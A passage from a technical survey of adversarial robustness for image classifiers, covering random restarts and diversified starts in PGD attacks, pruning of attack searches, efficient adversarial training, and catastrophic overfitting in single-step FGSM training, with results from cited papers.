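The formula holds for a single image, but it gives badly wrong results when p is an average over many images, because p varies greatly between them. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 91.8% under 100 PGD steps from one start. One start therefore fooled about 7% of the images that the network had got right. If p were 0.07 for every image, 20 starts would fool 77% of them and accuracy would fall to about 23%. The measured accuracy with 20 starts was 89.3%. Most images must have had a p of practically zero and a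 few per cent a p close to one, so the extra starts helped only on the images in between.

The chance p that a single starting point leads to an adversarial example varies between images. It is zero if the image has no adversarial example, and high if nearly every path runs into a large region of them. It is low if that region is small or lies behind a flat stretch of the loss, so that only a few starting points lead there. Evaluating 1 − (1 − p)^R at the average p always gives at least the average success rate across images, because the formula is concave in p.

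Restarts also need some careful bookkeeping:

```
for each image: fooled = false, worst_loss = -infinity

repeat R times:
    delta = random point of the perturbation set
    delta = result of K steps of PGD from delta
    for each image:
        if model(x + delta) is wrong:     fooled = true
        if loss(x + delta) > worst_loss:  store delta and its loss

robust accuracy = share of images with fooled = false
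```

The program has to combine the results image by image. If each of two runs fools 10% of the images and half of those are the same, robust accuracy is 85%, although each run alone gives 90%. The program also records errors separately from the loss, since the change with the highest cross-entropy is not always one that the model gets wrong. (A practical version stops working on an image once a start has fooled the model.)

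### Can training do without restarts?

Mądry and colleagues argue against restarts in training because each epoch brings a new start anyway. They are treating 20 starts spread over 20 epochs as equivalent to 20 starts at once, which is true only if it does not matter much which local maximum the search finds.

Training with one start minimises the average loss over the maxima that random starts lead to. Training with R starts minimises the expected value of the largest of R such losses. Suppose 2% of the starts for an image end at a loss of 3, the true worst case, and the rest end at 0.3. With one start, the expected loss is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.35. With 20 starts, it is 0.33 × 3 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 1.2. The rare maximum therefore determines about a third of the weight updates for this image with 20 starts, compared with a fiftieth with one. If instead every start ended at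 a loss between 0.28 and 0.32, the two averages could differ by at most 0.04, and the argument for a single start would be sound.

With the same numbers, 100 epochs with one start each give a 0.87 chance of at least one hit, but the expected number of hits is only two. Each hit produces one update, and the other 98 updates for that image come from ordinary maxima and may undo its effect. The weights also change between epochs, so p changes too, and a hit in the third epoch finds an adversarial example for weights that will be different by the hundredth. A hit at some point during training is therefore a much weaker result than a hit against the final weights.

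The case for a single start depends on the landscape study, so it is limited by that study's sample of ten images. A single start also takes less computation. Seven steps from each of 20 starts, plus the weight update, take 141 passes per batch, nearly 18 times the 8 passes needed with one start. Training could instead use the extra computation for more steps, a larger network or more data. The landscape study can't show which of these would give the most robust network, because that requires comparing finished networks trained each way.

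### What restarts have found in evaluation

The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues separate the effect of more starts from that of more steps:

| Steps per start | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, while increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points and added much less computation. Adding steps beyond 100 seems to have less effect. On the released MNIST network, Chiang and colleagues measured 92.52% accuracy after 100 steps and 91.91% after 500.

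Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, went up to 100 starts of 150 steps each. They attacked the first 1,000 test images, using the released MNIST network and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of their own:

| Dataset and ε | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, 0.325 | 74.9% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
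| MNIST, 0.35 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 25.8% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the second to tenth starts fooled the network on 30 more images, or 3.3 per start. The next 90 starts added seven images, or one for every 13 starts. Restarts mattered far more at ε = 0.35, slightly larger than the perturbations the network was trained on. There, a single start overestimated accuracy by 18 points, and 100 starts cut the measured accuracy by more than half. Many images evidently have adversarial examples at this ε that can be reached from only a few starting points.

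On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 99 further starts gained less than one point. This fits what Mądry and colleagues observed, that the paths and final losses of their searches were especially similar on CIFAR-10. It also fits Chiang and colleagues' measurements on the released CIFAR-10 network. Ten starts of 20 steps left 45.21% of images correctly classified, and one search of 100 steps left 45.29% with half as many gradient computations.

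PGD still missed adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 after 100 starts. Croce and Hein also ran their own attack, FAB, which approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, one run of FAB reduced accuracy to 23.8%, almost six points lower than 100 starts of PGD did. So on at least 58 of the 1,000 images, an adversarial example existed that all 100 PGD starts missed. Those starts all climbed the same cross-entropy loss with the same kind of step, and they shared its weaknesses. On MNIST at ε = 0.35, however, PGD with 100 starts did ten points better than FAB with 100.

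Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report a larger effect on CIFAR-10 in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a network adversarially on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then for five epochs on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 PGD steps and 57.2% under 100, so the search appeared to have converged. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher who had earlier used restarts against a defence called logit pairing, then attacked the network with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starts, which reduced its accuracy to 52.9%.

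Part of that fall may come from the choice of images, because Mosbach used 1,000 test images and the other figures appear to cover all 10,000. The standard error for a random sample of 1,000 is about 1.6 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 4.3 points, but it could easily explain one or two of them. The attack also took 100,000 gradient computations per image. Still, the example shows that when adding steps no longer improves an attack, we can infer little about what other starting points would find.

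These measurements, published between 2017 and 2020, come from small image networks. The gain per restart differs so much between the two datasets, and between neighbouring values of ε, that none of the measurements can be applied to a different network.

### Starting points that differ in what the network computes

Uniformly random starts differ in almost every pixel, but the network produces similar outputs for them. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the noise experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They drew ten starts for each of 100 images and found that the average distance between the resulting logits was 0.38. Two PGD steps from each start raised it only to 0.43.

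Their remedy, output-diversified initialisation, picks a random direction among the outputs and moves the image so that the outputs change in that direction:

```
w     = random values between -1 and 1, one per class
delta = random point of the perturbation set

repeat 2 times:
    g     = gradient of sum(w * logits(x + delta)) with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + eps * sign(g), -eps, eps)
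    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
```

Ordinary PGD then starts from this δ, and every restart draws a new w. Two steps of size ε can move a pixel from one edge of the ball to the other. The average distance between the logits rose to 6.41, about 17 times the value for uniform starts.

Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD for two fewer steps to offset the two steps that diversified initialisation added, so that both methods used the same amount of computation. With 20 starts each, accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell from 46.06% with uniform starts to 44.45% with diversified ones. On an ImageNet network it fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, and on MNIST from 90.31% to 90.21%, a difference close to the variation between trials. They suspect that the gain is larger for networks with more non-linear layers, where distance between inputs is a weaker guide to distance between outputs. The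 number and size of the initialisation steps hardly mattered, as ten combinations gave mean accuracies within 0.05 percentage points of each other.

Tashiro and colleagues' method can take far fewer gradient steps than plain restarts. It reached 44.45% with 400 steps per image, whereas a carefully tuned PGD attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.51%. On MNIST they found no such reduction, and their best result of 88.13% took a million steps per image.

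Using only one diversified start has a drawback, because the random direction may well raise the logit of the correct class and make PGD begin from a worse point than the clean image. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first diversified start was sometimes weaker than a uniform one, and that the advantage came with further restarts. The method therefore suits evaluation better than training, where each image usually gets one start per epoch.

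*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) also learns which directions are useful. It first runs PGD from diversified starts with random w and collects every w that led to an adversarial example. For each class, it adds up the collected values and keeps only the sign of the sum. In later starts, these signs guide two entries of w, and the rest are drawn at random. Later starts therefore depend on earlier successes, so the formula for independent starts doesn't apply to them.

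### A different target class for each restart

Restarts can also differ in the objective they maximize. The ordinary logit margin compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes at the current point. Early in the search, that highest logit may belong to a class that can never overtake the correct one, and the search then gets stuck trying to reach it.

Suppose again that δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and that two rivals have these margins over the correct class:

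> rival A: −0.2 − 0.1δ
>
> rival B: −0.5 + 0.8δ

At δ = 0, A has the larger margin. Climbing A's margin leads to δ = −1, where the margin is −0.1 and the model is still right. B's margin reaches 0.3 at δ = 1, so an adversarial example exists there. The two lines cross at δ = 1/3, and only starts above that point lead to the adversarial example, so p = 1/3. A search that climbs only B's margin succeeds from every starting point.

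Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, built an attack called MultiTargeted on this idea. It runs a separate search for each incorrect class, maximising that class's margin, and keeps the best result. Splitting the problem doesn't change the highest possible margin, because maximising over changes and classes gives the same result in either order. It can also make each search much easier. If the logits are linear in δ within the ball, each class's margin is linear too and has no false peaks, whereas the largest of several linear functions can have many.

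The attack lowered accuracy to 44.03% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, 88.36% on his MNIST network and 53.07% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. The two CIFAR-10 results put it first on the public leaderboards for those networks. Chiang and colleagues point out that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. Covering every rival class once takes nine searches on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein avoid this growth in a targeted version of FAB by trying only the rivals with the highest scores on the clean image.

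### Keeping old perturbations, or varying the search itself

A training program could also save the perturbation found for each image and start the next epoch's search from it. If the weights have changed little, the old perturbation is still a good one, and a few steps per epoch add up to one long search. For CIFAR-10 this means storing about 154 million numbers, and the program has to shift or mirror each stored perturbation whenever it crops or flips the image. Always resuming from the stored perturbation also removes the new random start in each epoch, on which Mądry and colleagues based their case against restarts, and the search can stay at a poor local maximum for many epochs. Occasional random starts would limit that risk.

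Variety can also come from the path instead of the starting point. With the random step sizes described in the previous section, Chiang and colleagues reached 45.20% on CIFAR-10 in a single run of 100 steps, matching ten ordinary searches of 20 steps each with half as many steps in total. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes an attack that combines the current gradient with the direction of the previous step. This places successive points farther apart than in Auto-PGD, without using randomness. Five random starts of 100 steps each and one deterministic run of 500 steps succeeded almost equally often, so restarts gave this attack almost no advantage over a longer search.

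## Pruning the search

Restarts make a search stronger but use more computation, and pruning is meant to save some of it. Papers use several names for pruning. "Successive halving" drops the worse half of a set of starts at intervals, "discarding" drops whole images, and "early stopping" ends a search before its last step. Most PGD programs draw their random starts in much the same way, but each pruning method has its own rule for what to cut and when.

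Dropping an image from the search is riskier than dropping one of its starts. A dropped image stays in the count of robust images even if an adversarial example exists, while dropping a start does no harm if another start reaches an adversarial example for the same image.

### Inputs that are already solved

The simplest rule is to skip an image once a search has made the model misclassify it. AutoAttack works this way, as Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and each attack starts from the original image. In some other attack sequences, the next attack starts from the perturbed image that the previous one produced.

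Stopping the search on an image once the model is fooled does not change robust accuracy, because an image counts as an error if at least one allowed change fools the model. This saves more computation on weaker models. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports that AutoAttack needed 51.2 million forward passes on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 65.88% accuracy under attack, and 3.1 million on one that fell to 1.35%. Most of the forward passes in an evaluation therefore go to images on which the attack never succeeds.

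Stopping a search at its first error can leave the loss below its maximum. Suppose a search crosses the decision boundary on its fifth step, with the correct class at probability 0.45 and the cross-entropy at 0.80. Five more steps might have lowered the probability to 0.05 and raised the loss to 3.00. Both results count as one error, but the inner loop of adversarial training is meant to maximize the loss, so a program that stops at the first error trains on a weaker example than the formula requires.

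### Starts that look unpromising

Successive halving comes from the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses before training begins. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, describe the procedure: give every candidate the same small budget, throw out the worse half, and repeat until one is left. For PGD restarts on a single image, it looks like this:

```
points = 16 random points of the perturbation set

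repeat:
    run 4 steps of PGD from each point in points
    if any result fools the model:  record the image as fooled
    if only one point is left:      stop
    points = the half with the highest loss
```

The five rounds run 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 searches for four steps each, which takes 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 124 gradient evaluations. Running all 16 starts for 20 steps takes 320. The search that survives every round still gets its full 20 steps. With a limit of 320 evaluations, halving could begin from 40 starts and use 308.

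The trouble is that the first cut comes after only four steps. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1 again, with the loss

> max(0, −δ) + 0.1 · max(0, δ) + 5 · max(0, δ − 0.6)

The left side climbs steadily to a peak of 1. The right side is almost flat as far as 0.6 and then climbs steeply to 2.1. Suppose the starts lie very close to 0, as they do in programs that add only a little noise to the clean input, and each step has size 0.1:

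| Steps taken | Loss of a path going left | Loss of a path going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.10 |

At step 4, every path going right ranks below every path going left. If at least eight of the 16 starts lie left of 0, which happens about 60% of the time, halving keeps eight paths that all go left, and the search misses the higher peak. Without halving, the search misses that peak only if all 16 starts lie left of 0, which has a one in 65,536 chance of happening. Moving the first cut to step 8 would solve the problem in this example, but would increase the number of evaluations from 124 to 184. In a real network, nobody knows in advance when the slow paths will start to climb, so it's unclear how late the first cut should be.

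Li, Jamieson and colleagues give a general condition for a safe cut. If two runs would end at different losses, their order is certain only once each run's current loss is guaranteed to be within half that difference of its final loss. Telling them apart therefore takes longer when losses settle slowly or when the final losses are close together, though cutting the better run does little harm if the final losses are close. A fixed budget forces a choice between many starts with short trials and few starts with long ones. Hyperband avoids this choice by running halving several times with different settings, from very aggressive cutting to none at all.

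Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, brought halving to adversarial attacks, focusing mainly on label-only attacks, in which the attacker sees only the class the model predicts and has no gradient. The attacks in their experiments look for the smallest change that fools the model. From about 400 random starts on one MNIST image, a white-box attack found changes with ℓ2 lengths between 1.41 and 1.47, while a label-only attack found changes with lengths between 1.36 and 1.55. The starting point matters much more for the label-only attack, so there is more to gain from keeping a large pool of starts and cutting it down.

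Their results on 100 MNIST images separate halving from the rest of their method:

| Label-only search | Average length of the change | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 start | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| 30 starts, all run to the end | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| 30 starts with halving | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| 30 starts, full BOSH | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| 100 starts, all run to the end | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |

Halving gave nearly the same result as running every start to the end, with about a fifth of the queries. The improvement to 0.91 came from resampling. After each cut, BOSH refills the pool with new directions that resemble the best fifth of those tried so far and differ from the rest. The best final direction usually came from these additions.

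When based on a white-box attack, BOSH lowered the average length on MNIST only from 0.96 to 0.91, a third of its improvement to the label-only attack. PGD is also a white-box attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that its final losses form narrow clusters, which suggests that BOSH would help it about as little. Halving reduces the computation that restarts need, but there is little reason to run many restarts when they all end at a similar loss.

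Xiao and colleagues found that the interval between cuts needed tuning, because cutting too early threw away good paths and cutting too late wasted queries. They chose the interval using a subset of images, and report that images from the same dataset often had similar best intervals.

### Images that look too hard

After the first few restarts, an evaluation spends nearly all its time on images for which it has not yet found an adversarial example. Many of these images have none within the perturbation limit, so further steps on them are wasted. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* introduces Adaptive Auto Attack, which tries to identify such images and stop attacking them.

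At the beginning of each restart, it ranks the images by logit margin and drops those with the lowest margins, which the model is furthest from misclassifying. The first restart drops nothing. The share dropped then grows by 10 percentage points with each restart until it reaches 90%, and by 3.5 points at a time from there to 97%. The number of steps per restart also grows, from 25 to 50, so the remaining images get longer searches.

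The rule is based on an experiment with five defended networks. Every image was attacked for 2,000 steps, and the ones on which the attack eventually succeeded were marked. In a second run, the marked images were in the top 60% by margin after 100 steps, and later in the top 5%. The default schedule fits this well, since it has used about 130 steps per image by the time it drops 40% of them. A network on which vulnerable images take longer to rise in the ranking would need a schedule that drops images more slowly.

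Discarding helped in all the ablations, though usually not by much. These are the accuracies of four networks under PGD with 500 steps per image:

| Network | PGD | With learned starting directions | With discarding as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65% | 59.61% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive | 54.29% | 53.37% | 53.23% |
| OAAT | 51.50% | 51.08% | 51.04% |
| Feature Scatter | 52.98% | 38.08% | 36.72% |

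Most of the improvement came from the starting directions. Discarding lowered accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.14 points on three networks and by 1.36 points on Feature Scatter. With both, the attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all of the nearly 50 networks tested, by 0.1 points on average, using about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes.

The attack never returns to an image that the rule drops, so that image counts as robust even if it has an adversarial example. The result is still a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but it is looser than the same search would give without dropping images. On these networks and with this schedule, the attack evidently found more adversarial examples with the steps it saved than it missed by dropping images, but a more aggressive schedule could reverse this.

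Sun and colleagues instead prune the candidate attacks. They search automatically for a good sequence of attacks, and testing every candidate on the whole dataset would take too long. So they sort the images by cross-entropy and pick a small set at even intervals along the ranking. They test candidates on this set early in the search and on all the images later. The set should include both easy and hard images because two attacks that differ only on hard images would look identical on easy ones.

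### Less work in training

Training uses the adversarial images themselves rather than a count of errors, so pruning the search changes what the network learns from. Researchers have tried taking fewer steps on images the model already gets wrong, taking fewer steps early in training, and leaving out some training images altogether.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop the ascent on each image soon after the model misclassifies it. They call this friendly adversarial training. The inner loop for one image becomes:

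```
extra = tau
repeat at most K times:
    if model(x + delta) is wrong:
        if extra = 0:  stop
        extra = extra - 1
    take one PGD step
```

With tau = 0 the search stops at the first error, and with tau = K it is ordinary PGD. An image that the model never misclassifies still gets all K steps.

Zhang and colleagues designed this partly to save time, but they also dispute that training should use the highest loss at all. They argue that a full search can push an image so far across the boundary that it lands among the clean images of another class, at least in the network's inner layers, and that a network that has to fit both learns badly. An example just across the boundary is already misclassified, and it still indicates where the boundary has to move. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as tau rose, while robust accuracy improved at first and levelled off at a tau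 of about 2.

On a large CIFAR-10 network, friendly training with ε = 8/255 gave 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with quoted figures of 87.30% and 45.80% for ordinary adversarial training. Friendly training with ε = 16/255, tested at 8/255, raised accuracy under PGD to 49.86% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.00%. Ordinary adversarial training on a smaller network failed when the training ε was that large.

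The speed gain shrinks during training because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Friendly training therefore progresses from weak examples to strong ones on its own. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, instead schedule the progression by epoch. Their method increases the number of steps linearly from a minimum in the first epoch to a maximum near the end, and shrinks the step size so that steps times size stays constant. On CIFAR-10 this total distance was 20/255, so training began with two steps of 10/255 and worked up to ten steps of 2/255. They argue that a rough search is enough early in training, when the network is still learning basic features, but that the search needs finer steps later because the loss rises more steeply around each image.

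They trained each method for 100 epochs on the same hardware:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20 PGD steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps throughout | 85.27% | 47.31% | 23,108 |
| PGD, 2 steps throughout | 90.16% | 31.70% | 6,913 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.30% | 41.34% | 14,586 |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 14,309 |

Amata matched ten-step training in 62% of the time. This is about the expected saving, since an average of six steps plus the weight update takes 7 passes per batch instead of 11. The row for two-step training shows that the later, longer searches are necessary.

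Friendly training took about as long as Amata but lost six points of robust accuracy, a much worse result than Zhang and colleagues reported. The two groups used different networks, and the outcome depends on tau, so a rival group's run is not decisive. Later tests with AutoAttack were more favorable. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* lists 53.51% robust accuracy for a network trained this way and 53.08% for a TRADES network of the same design. The evidence for Amata is also limited, because Ye, Li and colleagues tested with PGD and a margin-based attack, and PGD with few steps often overestimates robustness.

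Leaving out training images saves the most time and costs the most robustness. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, trained on 30% of CIFAR-10 and chose a new subset every 20 epochs. One version (Adv-GRAD-MATCH) picks images whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the gradient of the full dataset. The other (Adv-GLISTER) picks images that make the network do well on perturbed images from a held-out set. With TRADES as the training method, the results were:

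| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 82.73% | 49.06% | 416 |
| Bullet-Train | 84.60% | 47.93% | 193 |
| Adv-GLISTER, 30% of images | 77.62% | 41.61% | 121 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 30% of images | 75.67% | 42.19% | 138 |

According to the abstract, robustness is "similar or superior" to that from training on all the data, but the table shows a loss of about seven points. Bullet-Train, an earlier method, keeps every image but varies the computation it uses on each, depending on whether the model misclassifies the image even without an attack, only under attack, or not at all. It cut training time by more than half and lost about one point of robust accuracy. With MART, another variant of adversarial training, it cut the time by only 39% and lost three points. Even so, using less computation on some images seems a better tradeoff than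 dropping most of them.

Any scheme for choosing images should at least beat choosing them at random, but not all do. Li, Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that dropped images by their loss and did worse than random dropping in accuracy, robustness and speed. More recently, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) compared score-based and random pruning directly in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*. They scored each image by how much the model's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training, and kept the images with the highest scores. Computing these scores normally takes a full training run, which defeats the purpose of pruning, so they computed scores on a small subset and gave every other image a weighted average of its nearest neighbours' scores.

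After a quarter of CIFAR-10 was dropped, robust accuracy was 47.95% with random dropping, 50.39% with the estimated scores and 52.26% with the full scores. The advantage of using scores nearly vanished on a set of two million synthetic images. After half of those were dropped, robust accuracy was 63.13% with random dropping and 63.56% with the estimated scores, and clean accuracy was slightly lower with the scores (90.50% against 90.86%). The choice of which half to keep seems to matter little with that much data.

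### Checking what was cut

Except for skipping solved inputs, these rules all predict how a computation will end from an earlier measurement. Halving and discarding use the surrogate loss after a few steps. These predictions are least reliable where the gradients are misleading. If an image sits on a flat stretch of the loss, the search barely moves, the margin stays low, and the image looks the same as a truly robust one. The rule then discards images that needed a different start or a different loss.

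One way to estimate how many successful attacks pruning misses is to run the full search on a random sample of the discarded items. Suppose an attack on 10,000 test images has discarded 5,000 of them. Running the full search on 300 of those takes 6% of the compute needed for all 5,000. If the search fails on all 300, then with 95% confidence it would have succeeded on at most about 1% of the discarded images, so pruning raised the measured robust accuracy by at most about half a point. If it succeeds on 15 of the 300, the estimate is 250 missed images, or 2.5 points. The sample has to be random because the search is most likely to succeed on images just below the cut-off, and testing only those would exaggerate the loss.

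For successive halving, one can run all 16 starts to the end on a random 5% of the images and count how often a start that would have been cut leads to a misclassification when none of the survivors does. With the numbers above, this adds about 8% to the compute. The equivalent in training is to run the full-length search on an occasional batch and compare its loss with that of the shortened search.

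The test measures only what pruning has lost compared with the full search. If the full search is stuck on the same flat stretch, it will also fail to find adversarial examples for the sampled images, and the test won't reveal the problem.

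## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Adversarial training with a single gradient step in the inner loop takes about a quarter of the computation of training with seven-step PGD. Early in training, networks trained with FGSM, a single-step attack, are often nearly as robust as those trained with PGD. Then, in an otherwise normal run, the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, although its accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and preventing it is the goal of much of the work on fast adversarial training, which mostly means training with single-step attacks.

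### A collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In three runs of 100 epochs, catastrophic overfitting occurred between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy on held-out images attacked with ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The training loop does not reveal this drop because the loop computes the loss only on FGSM examples, which the network still classifies correctly.

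Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches. At that resolution the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Two checkpoints 100 batches apart, one on each side of the collapse, compare as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10 PGD steps | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

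The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After the collapse, the FGSM step is therefore unrelated to the direction in which a longer search finds adversarial examples. The network is in effect training on clean images, which is probably why its clean accuracy rises.

The cosine gives some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Measuring once per epoch misses this decline. Pan tried two standard early-warning statistics on the per-epoch curves of 11 runs that collapsed and found a signal in only three. Testing with short attacks doesn't help either, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was already breaking the network.

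Images become vulnerable at different times during the collapse. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and found that 16% of those that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller logit margins at the start. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

### From label leaking to random starts

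An early sign of trouble was higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of adversarial ones, depending on ε. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label, which the network can learn to use to classify the image. When the one-step attack did not use the correct label, accuracy on adversarial images was between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images, as expected.

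Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described the problem as one of optimisation. One-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM point instead of the highest loss in the perturbation set. A flexible network can make the FGSM loss small in two ways. It can become robust, or it can reach what they call a degenerate minimum, which *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes as

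> L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The two-input model from the section on projected gradient ascent has a small version of this. Its score was 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8, and adding the term 10 · max(0, 0.44 − x₁) put a fold in it that FGSM jumped over. These are the logistic losses with and without the fold:

| | Clean input | FGSM point | Worst allowed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fold | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
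| With the fold | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The fold lowers the FGSM loss to the clean loss, but the worst-case loss barely changes and the model still misclassifies the worst-case point. One-step training therefore favors the fold far more than its small effect on the worst-case loss justifies. Tramèr and colleagues also found that even undefended networks could easily classify FGSM examples computed on such networks, so the training had weakened the attack itself. They proposed taking some perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot change.

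One-step training became popular again with Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, who started the step at a random point:

```
delta = random values between -eps and eps
g     = gradient of cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y) with respect to delta
delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
```

Wong et al. (2020) used a step size of α = 1.25ε. They named catastrophic overfitting and reported that it could result from starting at the clean image, too large a step, or an unlucky choice of learning-rate schedule or number of epochs. To guard against it, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during the run and stopped training when it dropped.

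The random start delayed the collapse but did not remove its cause. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. It also helps less at larger ε. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested models at ε = 16/255 under a strong PGD attack (50 steps from each of ten starts). They measured 22.24% accuracy after single-step training with a random start and 30.65% after ten-step PGD training.

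### Why a random start helps at all

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so it trains only on the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. Training did not collapse, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners is harmless if the corners are well chosen.

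Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. Suppose the gradient signs do not depend on the random start. With a step of 1.25ε, a pixel reaches the edge of the ball with probability 0.625 and otherwise lands between 0.25ε and ε from its clean value. The mean squared change per pixel is then 0.79ε², so a typical perturbation is about 11% shorter than an FGSM one. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge and the advantage disappears. Consistent with this, they found that random-start training collapses when the step is too large.

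Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, argue instead that the random start helps the network recover from collapse. They trained with plain FGSM from the clean image and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while random-start training without the PGD batches collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that a few batches of better perturbations can undo a recent collapse, but not that random starts work mainly by helping the network recover.

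### Four accounts of the collapse

FGSM finds the worst case if the loss is linear across the ball, so the most direct explanation for its failure is that the loss is no longer close to linear. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255, although both points lie along the same line from the clean image. The network had fitted the regions around the clean image and the training perturbation but not the gap between them, where a multi-step attack could stop.

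They also tracked several possible warning signs. One of these, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the step, began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. This agrees with Pan's measurements and is the best evidence that linearity is lost before robustness.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed training images whose loss is lower than that of the clean image. A one-step attack is meant to raise the loss, but it can produce these examples when the loss is curved. Lin found that they become more common around the collapse, and that training on them bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them with a penalty prevented the collapse. However, Teymourian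 and colleagues found that the share of abnormal examples in the batch rose later than the gradient cosine fell. Abnormal examples therefore seem more likely to speed up a collapse through this feedback loop than to start it.

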